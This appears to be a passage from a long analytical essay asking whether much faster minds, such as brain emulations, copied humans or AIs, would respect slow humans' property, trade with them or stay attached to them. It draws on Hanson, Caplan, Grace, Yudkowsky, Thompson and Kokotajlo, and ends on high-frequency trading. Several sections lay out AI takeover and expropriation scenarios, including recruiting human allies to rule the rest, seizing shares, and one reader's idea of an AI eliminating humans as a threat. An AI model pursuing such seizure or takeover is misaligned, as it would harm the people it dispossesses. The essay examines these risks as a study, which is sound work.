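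Filan doubted that anyone would build an AI that wanted to retire, and Assadi didn't want his case to depend on that. His reply works better for ems, who would retire because human minds wear out. But it gives a reason only to ems who have savings or expect to have some. A copy that will exist for three hours has no such reason unless it cares about other copies of the same person.

### When those reasons would fail

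Assadi allows that his argument fails if a single mind becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else's cooperation, or if artificial minds coordinate so well that they can do without property rights. One of these exceptions could apply in Hanson's economy, even though it has a great many ems. Hanson expects all the copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to trust each other more than families or identical twins do, and he expects the top few clans to own a slowly growing share of the capital. A handful of clans might be able to agree on whom to rob and believe each other's promises to rob nobody else.

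The most dangerous possibility is a rule that protects every em, working or retired, and excludes biological humans. Retired ems could safely support it because they would know it covered them. Assadi replies that most possible divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that humans and AIs who had worked together for years would belong to the same organisations. He thinks seizure is more likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a separate and much weaker one, as when British settlers arrived in Tasmania. An em era lasting a year or two would leave humans little time to form such ties, although the ems would remember having been human.

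Humans could also remove the ems' reason to respect property by denying them any of their own. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law humans and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other even though the fight would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Enslaved ems would have good reason to want the property system gone, and Hanson thinks em slavery is possible, though not very profitable when wages are so low.

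Humans might lose their wealth without any theft. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, predicts that humans' comfortable retirement won't last, because wilier ems will outcompete them. A person who asks for a night to think while negotiating with an em at k = 1,000 gives the em most of a year to prepare. People could hire fast ems to manage their money, but they would have trouble checking the work. Ems could also tax idle owners a little more each year, which might frighten other owners less than outright seizure would.

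The harm could equally be a side effect, as it often is for chimpanzees. Em cities would be too hot and crowded for humans, who would have the rest of the planet "at least for a while", as Hanson told MIT IDE. According to Reason, he expects later economies to be able to fill the Earth within a few decades. Growth, more than fast thinking, would then use up the land, and people would need deeds to their houses and also laws against ruining the air and water.

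### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thought the book neglected biological humans, the people its readers would care about most. He argued on Econlib that an author with no opinion on whether ems are conscious would have split the book evenly between ems and humans. In a shorter Econlib piece, he estimated that humans actually got "more like 2%" of it.

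In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered the demand that his book cover humans and ems equally. He said that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era", so equal coverage would have meant a very short book. Caplan called this bizarre in his reply on Econlib, because by Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and politics.

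Caplan has a point, because those are large changes by any ordinary standard. A book about ems can reasonably focus on them, but a reader who wants to know whether slow people would stop mattering will notice how little of the book is about slow people.

They also disagreed about the word "marginalized". Caplan said nobody would call people marginal if they owned most of the world's assets, and that ems would dominate humans no more than employees dominate shareholders. Hanson agreed humans could own most of the em world for a while and so direct how its spare resources were spent. He had used the word because audiences at his talks were upset that humans would no longer be central. But in reply to a reader on Caplan's page, he asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies.

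Caplan's most serious objection is about time. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he argued, many generations would pass in one human year, and the chance per year would be around 40%. With n generations a year, the calculation is:

risk per year = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

To get 40%, n has to be about 100, which at k = 1,000 means a new generation every ten subjective years. With thirty-year generations, the risk is about 15%. If a generation lasts as long as Hanson's hundred-year career, the risk is about 5%, which would still be alarming for anyone hoping for a long retirement. Caplan chose the 0.5% for illustration, so none of these figures is a forecast.

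The reasoning behind the numbers is sound if the danger grows with subjective time, as it would if it came from quarrels, new ideologies or fading gratitude. Physical bottlenecks reduce the danger only a little, because although ems would need vehicles and robots to take someone's farm, they could take someone's shares by changing a record on a computer. So speed adds something to premise 4 here, because it turns a small risk in each em lifetime into a large one in each human lifetime.

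Hanson replied that Caplan was reading him as more reassuring than he meant to be. He had called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan asked again whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. (Caplan didn't expect a massacre himself. He thought firms would copy only the most docile workers, and that ems would almost certainly never exist.)

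### Rich, retired and outvoted

In Hanson's scenario, cheap copying is enough to make humans economically irrelevant as workers. They stay relevant as owners for as long as ems need human-owned land and capital. But Hanson expects humans' share of the world's wealth to fall even while their total wealth grows quickly.

Humans would lose most of their political influence simply by being outnumbered. If there were a trillion ems with one vote each, eight billion humans would have less than 1% of the votes. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. With a trillion ems at k = 1,000, humanity would then have about one vote in 125,000. Human institutions would also be too slow to respond, since a parliament elected for four years could sit through the whole em era without facing the voters. Company shares, however, usually carry the same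 votes regardless of how fast their owners think.

The scenario doesn't imply that humans would be morally irrelevant. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, though not respect, and he relies on law because it can protect people whom nobody particularly cares about. But property law protects only people who have property. Ems could obey it perfectly and still let a person who owned nothing starve, unless some ems or rich humans chose to help.

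## Trade with ants: would slow humans still be useful?

People who own nothing may still be able to sell their work. If fast minds needed work that slow people do, they would have a selfish reason to treat us decently. Premise 4 would then be wrong even if they had no feelings about us.

When somebody suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. The reply assumes that ants have nothing we want, and that we would take it if they did. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls and carry glue to a crack. Nobody can force ants to do this work.

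Ants would also be cheap. A million of them eat about 2 kg of food a day, which is $3 worth of sugar, and Grace raises the wage to $5 a day because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small marsupial, in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so a colony could keep its floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

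We have no way to make a deal with ants. We can't tell them which floor to clean or that the sugar is payment, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Grace thinks even a tiny vocabulary would help. If ants could understand that leaving the house immediately would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

She concludes that ants are a poor guide to our future with AI, because AI can talk to us. She accepts that AI will probably do everything humans can at some point, but she thinks we might keep "a bunch of niche uses for a while".

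### Chimpanzees and dogs

If communication were the only obstacle, people should do more business with chimpanzees than with ants. Chimpanzees in laboratories have learned to hand over tokens for food, and some at Chimfunshi learned to put balls in a machine for peanuts. They seem to grasp payment, at least when it comes straight away, but people rarely hire them. One reader of the ant essay thought that no service a chimpanzee could offer was worth the $20,000 or more a year it costs to keep one, especially as it might attack at any moment.

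The main thing people want from wild chimpanzees is the forest they live in. Chimpanzees can't sell it, and people don't need their help to cut it down. People can also kill chimpanzees for meat without their cooperation. Being able to bargain protects the weaker side only if the stronger side wants something it can't easily take.

The same reader pointed out that people communicate quite well with dogs, yet mostly own them rather than trade with them. Even a dog whose film work earns its trainer a lot of money gets only treats in return. When wolves wouldn't do what people wanted, people bred animals that would. This is a strong objection to Grace. People have also enslaved others who spoke their language, which is more worrying for us because it shows that a shared language makes bargaining possible but doesn't guarantee a fair bargain.

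Still, slow humans could bargain in ways that dogs can't. They can ask for money, refuse a job, remember a broken promise and warn others about whoever broke it. The fast mind would understand all this, since it is human too.

### Four conditions

Another reader listed four conditions for trade with ant colonies. We would have to be able to talk to the ants easily, they would have to keep their bargains and reliably do some task, and there would have to be no technology that could do that task with fewer resources. The reader expected the last condition to fail between humans and a superintelligence, because some machine could use fewer resources to do anything a human does.

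A fast human mind could find tasks that slow people can do reliably, since we already do such tasks for each other. Relying on us to keep bargains is a little harder. One reader worried that if even 1% of humans wanted to sabotage the work, hiring any of us might not be worth the risk. But employers already know that some of their staff will steal, and they manage that risk with references, contracts and the police.

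Whether machines can replace us depends on technology. Thinking faster affects only how soon that technology arrives, since somebody would still have to build and test the machines in ordinary time.

### Being worse at everything

Slow humans might be worth hiring even if the fast mind did everything better. Suppose a mind at k = 1,000 controls a robot body that moves at about human speed, and repairing a boiler takes its full attention.

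| Output in one clock hour | Fast mind | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, if it only writes | 1,000 | 1 |
| Boilers, if it only does repairs | 2 | 1 |

In the time the fast mind takes to repair a boiler, it could write 500 reports. The human could write only one in the time they take to repair a boiler. Suppose the human repairs two boilers in exchange for 100 reports. The fast mind saves an hour, in which it writes 1,000 reports, so it is 900 ahead after handing over 100. The human gets 100 reports for two hours' work, instead of the two they could have written in that time. Economists call this comparative advantage. Both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is larger in some tasks than in others.

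That last condition matters a great deal when the only difference is speed. If the fast mind could also repair 1,000 boilers an hour, it and the slow person would each give up exactly one report per boiler repaired, and neither could gain by trading. Slow people have something to sell because parts of the work don't speed up when thinking does, and those parts would be our livelihood.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) applies comparative advantage to a superintelligence that wants zinc. Even if it were better than humans at producing zinc, it might leave that work to them, because its computing power would be more valuable for something like interstellar engineering.

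None of this guarantees a living wage. If the fast mind can rent a second robot that repairs boilers for 50 cents a boiler, it won't pay a human more than that. A human who repairs one boiler an hour then earns at most $4 in an eight-hour day. Both sides still gain from the deal, but the human may not be able to afford food and a room, especially if fast minds want the same land.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) gives the example of horses, which comparative advantage did not save from slaughter when cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could pull as well as before, but a farmer with a tractor had little reason to pay for their feed.

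### Seventy-seven dollars

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on the assumption that both sides keep what they have. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived there.

His essay replies to people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines them surrounding the Sun with a shell that collects all its light. They would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of their energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion was $77, which he won't send you just because he can afford to.

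Yudkowsky compares buying our sunlight from superintelligences to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to want the Oreo and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, we would have to turn the sunlight into something that superintelligences valued more than whatever they could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if we could.

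He is right that great wealth doesn't make anyone generous. As he says, nearly everything depends on the words "if he wanted to", and his argument is explicitly about minds that don't care about us. Some readers replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that a superintelligence might care about us a little. A mind copied from a human brain is more likely than most to care about us (whether its affection would last is discussed under the case of a fast person with slow friends).

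Matthew Barnett, another of Yudkowsky's readers, argued that the strong can have reason not to attack the weak even if they feel no affection for them. Billionaires regularly pay workers more than $77 for their labor. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but would presumably lose more than it gained. Victims resist, other people enforce rules against robbery, and anyone who hears about an attack trusts the attacker less. Even small losses from these responses can prevent an attack if they exceed the gain.

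Others answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everybody with almost no effort. Perhaps it could, but that requires a new invention as well as speed. Until fast minds had that technology, they would depend on a world that slow people partly run. At k = 1,000, a one-week strike at the port that supplies their spare parts would last 19 subjective years for them. That would also give them plenty of time to work out how to manage without dockers, so the threat of a strike might not work for long.

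### Taxing and stealing

Thompson considers a harder case, in which the superintelligence doesn't care about us, is too strong for anyone to punish, and has no rivals we could flee to. It might still choose not to take everything, because people who lose all they produce this year have little reason to produce much next year.

Suppose it can steal 100 units of zinc now but will then get only 10 a year, or it can tax people 30 units every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year, compared with a unit now. Adding up all the years, taxing pays at least as well as stealing if:

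30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

This works out to δ ≥ 7/9, or about 0.78. A superintelligence that values next year's zinc at 78% or more of this year's will tax people, and a less patient one will rob them. Thompson expects a digital mind to be very patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

But there is a reason to expect the opposite from a mind that differs from ours only in speed. At k = 1,000, next year's zinc is a thousand subjective years away. The mind would have to discount the future by no more than 0.025% per subjective year to value that zinc at 78% of this year's. If it discounted by 3%, which would be fairly patient for a human, next year's zinc would be worth less than a trillionth of zinc today. So a selfish fast mind would rob us in cases where an equally selfish person at our speed might tax us. The fast mind could avoid the long wait by pausing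 itself until the next delivery, if it were willing to fall behind its fast rivals.

Taxation would not be a good outcome for us either. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to a slave owner who provides food and medicine because healthy slaves produce more. The reasoning also holds only while people produce something worth taxing. If machines could produce more zinc from the same land, the superintelligence would gain more by clearing the people off it.

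One defence Thompson describes suits people who sell their work well. They produce only enough for themselves until the buyer pays in advance, because nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson adapts this from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. But the buyer must be willing to wait for the goods, which a fast mind would find hardest.

### Asking a slow person for help

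Even explaining a job to a slow person could take a long time. At k = 1,000, a ten-minute live conversation takes the fast mind about 167 subjective hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work, if it gives the conversation its whole attention. One reader of the ant essay thought a speed difference like this would almost certainly be a barrier to communication.

Our slowness would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't put us in the position of the ants. The fast mind could write us a note in a few subjective minutes. If it dealt with humans often, it could run a copy of itself at human speed (k = 1) to handle those dealings, which would take little compute.

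Waiting for the work is a bigger problem. Suppose the note asks somebody to spend eight hours comparing insurance policies. Even if they start at once and work without a break, the fast mind waits about 333 subjective days for the answer. It could have done the same thinking itself in 29 seconds of clock time. If the person sends back a question and then goes to lunch for an hour, that adds six subjective weeks.

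Delegating the job might still save the fast mind effort, since writing the note and checking the result might take it an hour, against eight for doing everything itself. But another fast mind could do the job from the same note in half a minute of clock time. At the dollar per subjective hour assumed earlier for an em's computing, those eight subjective hours of work would cost $8. A slow human would have to charge less than $8 for the day to make up for the delay.

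Even free help can take more work than it saves. Another reader gave the work of delegating as a reason not to supervise ten master's students, even if all ten were among the cleverer ones.

Slow people would fare better in jobs that need hands. If fitting a boiler involves four hours of lifting and joining pipes, a robot with a fast mind might take nearly as long as a plumber. However well the fast mind planned the job and instructed others, somebody would still have to carry the boiler upstairs. The plumber's wages would depend on the price of robots, so manual work would offer people little security once robots were cheap and dexterous.

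Legal authority could stay valuable for longer, because being clever doesn't confer it. A fast mind may work out within a second what a judge ought to decide, but it can't issue the ruling. If it wants to build on somebody's field, it needs the owner's consent. An owner who takes a month to reply keeps it waiting for more than eighty subjective years, so it might pay a lot for a quick answer. People could also be paid to get out of the way, as Grace wanted to pay the ants to do, for example by moving house or dropping an objection to a new power line. People can sell their consent or cooperation in these cases only while somebody enforces their right to refuse.

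Human taste is harder to price, because a fast copy of a person has it too. The copy could choose between two tunes as well as the original could, and much sooner. But a company selling soup to slow humans needs some of them to taste it to find out whether they like it. People also pay extra for a bowl handmade by a particular potter, even when a factory bowl holds soup just as well. Fast minds that remember being human might keep that preference.

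These kinds of work would reward people very unevenly. Someone who owned a field beside a power station might get rich by signing one agreement, but a translator with no land would struggle to find work, because a fast mind could translate a whole document while the translator was still reading the first few pages.

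## A fast person with slow friends: would interest and loyalty last?

Trade protects slow people only while fast minds want something from them. A fast mind copied from a human brain would also start with plenty of affection, which could protect people who have nothing to sell. Whether premise 4 holds for such a mind depends partly on how long that affection lasts.

Suppose a woman called Ruth is dying at 40 and has her brain copied into software. The copy starts running at k = 1,000 at eight o'clock on a Monday morning. She has all of Ruth's memories, and she loves Ruth's husband Tom, their nine-year-old daughter Ella and an old friend called Jo just as Ruth did. (Philosophers disagree about whether she *is* Ruth, but she would answer to the name.)

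| What happens at home | Clock time since the start | Ruth's time |
|---|---|---|
| Tom finishes asking how she feels | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Ella comes home from school | 7½ hours | 10 months |
| Ella goes to bed | 13 hours | 18 months |
| Tuesday's breakfast | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Breakfast the following Monday | 1 week | 19 years |
| Ella is ten | 1 year | 1,000 years |

By Thursday afternoon, Ruth has lived in software for as long as she had been a mother before. After a week, she has lived through 59 years there, while her daughter Ella is seven days older. Ruth would have to wait 9,000 years, as she experiences time, to see Ella turn 18.

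### Why she might drift away

In an online debate about thinkism, one reader found it hard to imagine why a hugely accelerated AI would feel any connection to humans or their world, which would seem to it to have almost stopped. In the film *Her* (2013), the popular version of this story, an AI falls in love with a man, begins to find the spaces between his words almost endless, and leaves with other AIs.

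There is some evidence that slow replies can weaken a working relationship. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, studied six people who spent 120 days in sealed chambers in Moscow, simulating a flight to the moon. Messages between the crew and mission control took five minutes each way, except in the first and last ten days, when they could talk by phone with no delay. They had 320 conversations in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in all, and 34 in the last ten, lasting 77 minutes.

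As the weeks went by, the crew also mentioned fewer problems, made fewer requests and grew closer to each other. Supolkina and colleagues call this "detachment". Contact increased for a while when the crew simulated a moon landing, so they could still take an interest in mission control when something was happening.

Ruth would have a harder time than the crew. They waited at least ten minutes for an answer, but ten minutes for her is 0.6 seconds of clock time, and Tom can hardly begin a sentence that quickly. She would also live through 120 days before eleven o'clock on the first morning. But mission control was the crew's employer, not their family, and the researchers left private messages out of the study. A crew that has learned its job also has less to ask about, with or without a delay.

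Ruth's growing experience might separate her from her family even if they could answer her immediately. Vinge thought that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could then have with its earlier self. If Ruth came to find her earlier self strange, Tom would probably seem strange to her too. Most adults are fond of the child they were at nine, despite having little in common with that child, but we don't know whether such fondness would last a thousand years.

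### Eighteen months by bedtime

Better evidence about affection comes from people whose lives have moved apart. In *Managing Relationship Decay*, Roberts and Dunbar (2015) followed 25 school-leavers from an English city for 18 months as they started university or work. The school-leavers listed 1,291 relatives and friends in total and rated how close they felt to each on a ten-point scale.

On average, the school-leavers grew closer to their relatives and less close to their friends. Each had an inner circle of people they would turn to in a crisis or whose death would devastate them. After 18 months, 70% of the relatives in those circles remained, but only 49% of the friends. Long-standing and close friendships weakened as much as other friendships.

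Extrapolating from these teenagers to Ruth, who lives through 18 months in about 13 hours, is a big step. But if her friendships changed as theirs did, Jo would have about an even chance of still being in her inner circle when Ella went to bed on the first day. Most of the movement out of the teenagers' inner circles happened in the first nine months, which Ruth would live through before Ella got home from school.

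The extrapolation may be too hopeful, because the school-leavers contacted old friends less often but didn't stop. The average time since they had last been in touch with a friend rose from 28 days to 129. Ruth experiences 129 days in three hours of Jo's time, so Jo would have to get in touch several times a day to match that. *The costs of family and friends*, an earlier paper by Roberts and Dunbar, also found that a drop in contact affected friendships more than family ties.

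It may also be too gloomy, since few 18-year-olds have a child or a long marriage. In any case, Ruth lives through 19 years in one of our weeks, and we can't infer much from 18 months of data about how she would feel by then.

Students who went to university in their home city lost as much closeness to old friends as those who moved away, so distance doesn't seem to have weakened the friendships. Students who made more new friends lost more closeness to their old friends and relatives. Roberts and Dunbar suggest that the new friends took time the old ones would have had. Ruth's chances of staying close to Tom and Jo therefore depend a good deal on whether she has anyone else to talk to.

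### Alone, or among other fast people

If Ruth is the only fast person in the world, she has a strong reason to slow down, because she has nobody for company between Tom's question and her chance to answer it. She can run at k = 1 during dinner and miss nothing, since nothing else is happening at her faster speed. She might well choose to live at k = 1 most of the time and speed up only when she has a lot of reading to do.

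Now suppose a million other people run at k = 1,000. Ruth has colleagues and neighbours among them and, after a few days of clock time, perhaps a second husband. An hour at home means missing six weeks of everything else in her life.

Even so, keeping in touch might be easier than it sounds. Suppose Ruth runs fast for a year of her own time and then slows down for an hour with her family. Her fast friends would see her disappear for six weeks, though only an hour would have passed for her. Her family would see her about every ten hours. Tom might think she was very attentive, even though she would be seeing him for only an hour a year, about as often as some people see a cousin they like.

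Letters would be just as lopsided. If Ruth wrote every Sunday, Tom would get a letter every ten minutes, day and night. If he took an hour to answer one, she would wait six weeks, about as long as a letter might take to cross the Atlantic in the eighteenth century. People kept up marriages and friendships despite such delays, but both correspondents had to wait.

Ruth could also leave a second copy of herself at home, running at k = 1. That copy would have no special difficulty staying fond of Tom and Ella, since she would live through their days with them. But the fast Ruth might still drift away from Tom and Ella, and from her slow copy too.

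If fast people can have children, their descendants would be even further removed. In one year of clock time, they could live through a thousand years, or about forty generations. Tom could by then be a distant ancestor of some of them and still be going about his ordinary life.

### Bored people are not usually dangerous

People often care for others who offer little conversation. Parents sit up at night with babies who can't talk, and dog owners spend a lot on vets. People tend graves and keep promises to the dead, who will never reply. So Ruth might keep loving Ella even if, for Ruth, Ella's ten-second sentences last three hours and years pass between visits.

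These examples show that someone can matter to us without being interesting to talk to, but not that her love would last indefinitely. A baby soon begins to smile and talk, a dog responds at once, and most graves get few visitors after a couple of generations.

Even if Ruth's affection ran out, boredom would give her no reason to harm anyone. The lowest score on Roberts and Dunbar's scale was for "someone you never see or hear from", and most of us have hundreds of former classmates like that and wish them no harm. The reader who doubted that a fast AI would feel connected to us also imagined being such an AI and spending the first few seconds working out how to eliminate the threat from humans. But that motive is fear, not boredom, and Ruth would have it only if she believed Tom was dangerous.

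Neglect is a more realistic worry. If Ruth manages the family's savings and stops paying attention, Tom could lose the house even though she never wanted him to. Fast people might also build something noisy next door without meaning any harm, much as farmers clear forests where chimpanzees live.

People also feel affection for very few others. The school-leavers in Roberts and Dunbar's study each listed about 52 relatives and friends. Hanson expected an em economy to draw on perhaps a thousand originals at one stage. If each original had 52 relatives and friends, with no overlaps, about one slow person in 150,000 would have a friend or relative in the fast world.

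### Conquest among equals

Throughout history, people have conquered and enslaved strangers with the same kind of mind as their own. If speed gave fast humans enough power, they might do the same to slow ones, even though both were human.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish conquests depended heavily on diplomacy. The Spaniards had better weapons, but their guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They won a battle, gained allies and used those allies in the next battle. Local allies made up about 98% of Hernán Cortés's army in Mexico. Francisco Pizarro also relied on local forces when he conquered the Inca empire a decade later.

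Smallpox helped the Spaniards, though how much is disputed. But it can't explain the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the region, according to *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo's earlier post.

The Spaniards needed the people of Mexico as soldiers, and later as workers and officials, whereas nobody has needed an army of chimpanzees to defeat other chimpanzees. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards left many local rulers in place, took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and gave favoured status to the Tlaxcalans, who had fought on their side. A fast society that wanted to rule slow humans could similarly recruit some of us with promises and use those recruits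 to control the rest.

Being understood and needed could make things worse for the conquered. People have taken forests from chimpanzees, but no one has made whole chimpanzee communities pay tribute or work in silver mines. Cruelty like the conquistadors' also has little to do with a gap in understanding. Winter's *Conquest* describes how the Spanish priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who saw some of the conquest himself and wrote an account of it in 1542, accused them of slaughtering mostly peaceful people and taking pleasure in it.

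Las Casas is also evidence that conquered people can win allies among the conquerors. His campaigning helped bring about laws in 1542 that limited forced labour. Settlers in Peru rebelled against the laws and killed the viceroy sent to enforce them. In 1550, the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquests by arguing that the peoples of the Americas were inferior in reason and naturally suited to being ruled.

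Sepúlveda's argument should make us cautious about premise 3. He justified conquests that had already happened by claiming a mental gap that didn't exist. Fast people who wanted our land could point to a real difference, and argue that people who seem to them to take three hours to finish a sentence can't be trusted to manage land.

The Spanish conquests are therefore a better comparison than chimpanzees for what fast humans might do to slow ones. They support the fear in premise 4 that we would be treated badly, but not the reason it gives. The conquistadors wanted gold, land and converts, and those aims didn't depend on thinking faster than the people they conquered. Greater speed could help people with such aims succeed, but it wouldn't by itself give Ruth those aims.

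### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

A moral rule might protect strangers if affection can't. Vinge attributed one such rule, the Meta-Golden Rule, to the mathematician I. J. Good and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered it from the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Vinge thought it was a wonderful idea but said most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it was so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

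Someone running at k = 1,000, like Ruth, does have something to gain from looking after slower people. Faster hardware may be on its way, and minds at k = 1,000,000 would find Ruth as slow as she finds Tom. She would then be much safer if the fast customarily looked after the slow. If she helped to establish that custom now, she might benefit from it within a few months of clock time.

But the faster minds would have to follow the rule too, and they might not care how she had treated Tom. Whoever was fastest and expected to stay so would gain nothing from it. The rule would work best where people often changed speed, so that someone fast this week might be slow the next. This resembles Hanson's argument that working ems would protect retired ones because they expected to retire themselves. Good's rule goes further because it would also cover biological humans, who would have to treat chimpanzees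 better than most have done.

### Whose hour counts for more?

Fast people could sincerely follow a moral rule and still put slow people last, depending on how they measured time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that when the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured in subjective time. They stated this principle without arguing for it, and illustrated the problem with an emulated person sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four years by the clock would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take 35 hours by the clock.

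If subjective time counts, an hour of pain by the clock is as bad for Ruth as six weeks of similar pain is for Tom. A doctor who could see only one of them in the next hour should see Ruth. Eight million people at her speed would live through as much subjective time each day as all eight billion humans. A hospital or government might therefore put fast people first nearly every time, even if nobody in charge thought slow people were inferior.

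The principle doesn't make Tom's pain count for less, though. If he and Ruth each have toothache for one subjective day, the toothaches are equally bad. Ruth's is more urgent only because she gets through the day in a minute and a half. The principle wouldn't excuse hurting Tom, or ignoring him when Ruth was well.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen rejects the idea that a pain is worse just because it feels longer. One theory is that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us, as people report after car accidents. But the speed of someone's other thoughts doesn't seem to make a toothache worse in itself. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Mogensen objects that some minds might have continuous experience, without frames.

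Many people find a thought experiment about replayed lives more convincing than any theory. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's brain, from birth to death. A computer then simulates her life twice, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Both runs contain the same experiences in the same order, so it seems neither could be better than the other.

To say that the two lives feel the same throughout, we have to match each moment in one with a moment in the other. Mogensen points out that if we match them by subjective time, we assume that subjective time is what counts. Matching them by the clock would assume that clock time counts instead. We also can't accept just any matching in which the paired moments feel the same. Imagine a mind with almost no memory that feels one constant pain. Every moment of a one-second pain could be matched with a moment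 of a two-second pain, and no pair would feel different, but two seconds of pain is surely worse than one.

This is a good objection to the argument from replayed lives, but its conclusion is hard to accept in a case like Ruth's. In four subjective years in prison, she could read hundreds of books, lose her temper many times and give up hope more than once. It seems wrong to say that she lost only 35 hours. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on how to add up wellbeing, describes the intuition in favour of subjective time as very strong when the two measures differ a lot. Mogensen's argument is mainly about pleasant and unpleasant sensations, so it may be right about toothache while leaving out much of what makes a prison sentence bad.

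### An AI that starts with no attachments

An AI that isn't a copy of anybody would start without a friend like Tom. We could then learn very little from the studies of students and their friends, because they measure how existing affection changes. Whether the AI cared about slow people would depend on what its makers had trained it to value and whether the training had worked, so we couldn't count on it caring even at the start.

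But such an AI might also lack some human faults. Vinge thought that humans had evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". It needn't want status or revenge, or be afraid of us.

An AI needn't get bored either. Humans and animals do, and much of the case for estrangement depends on a fast mind getting bored too. An AI that never got bored could wait three hours for Ella to finish her sentence without minding, though it might also not care what she was trying to say.

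## Share trading and AI agents: where machines already act faster than people

Machines already act faster than people on stock exchanges and in software companies, but these machines differ from us in more than speed. A trading program reacts far more quickly than a person but can do little besides trade. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do a great deal, but they are better than people at some things and worse at others, so it is hard to tell how much of what they achieve comes from speed. Still, both cases show how people have fared so far alongside faster machines.

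### Races for two pounds

High-frequency trading firms use programs that send and cancel orders within millionths of a second. Some of their profit comes from racing to act on news that everybody already has. Suppose a contract that tracks the share prices of the largest American companies jumps in price in Chicago, while a trader elsewhere is still offering, at the old price, to sell a fund that holds the same shares. Everyone watching knows the offer is now too cheap, so rivals rush to accept it while the trader rushes to cancel it. Economists call the profit a rival makes by getting there first latency arbitrage.

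Ordinary trading records leave out failed orders. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing only the winner of a race. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange on the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. These messages included the failed orders, which showed who had lost each race and by how much.

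The study found about 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, at least 25,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead.

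These races accounted for about 22% of trading in the hundred companies' shares. The average prize was about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The rivals have the same information and want the same thing, so this is about as close as real markets get to a contest of pure speed. Even a tiny lead is enough to win, because the exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. A firm that is ten microseconds ahead gets the whole £2, and it would get no more if it were a full second ahead.

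Slower traders pay for this indirectly. Anyone who offers to trade at a stated price risks a fast firm accepting the offer after it has gone out of date, so they ask for a slightly better price to cover the risk. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the resulting cost at about 0.005% of the value of a trade, or £5 on £100,000. Across the world's stock markets, the sums at stake are around $5 billion a year. Much of the money goes to the top six firms from other professional traders, some of whom are fairly fast themselves.

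Slow investors have nevertheless gained from computerised trading overall. Trading costs fell, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, as computers replaced people on trading floors. Slow investors also still own most of what the fast firms trade. A pension fund that holds a company's shares for ten years pays the £5 when it buys and again when it sells. In between, it collects dividends and votes at annual meetings.

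This is reassuring about premise 2, because programs that act many thousands of times faster have taken only a small amount from each trade. But the programs have no use for wealth of their own, and the people they trade for set their limits and can switch them off. So the races provide little evidence about premise 4, which concerns fast minds that act for themselves.

### Making everyone wait

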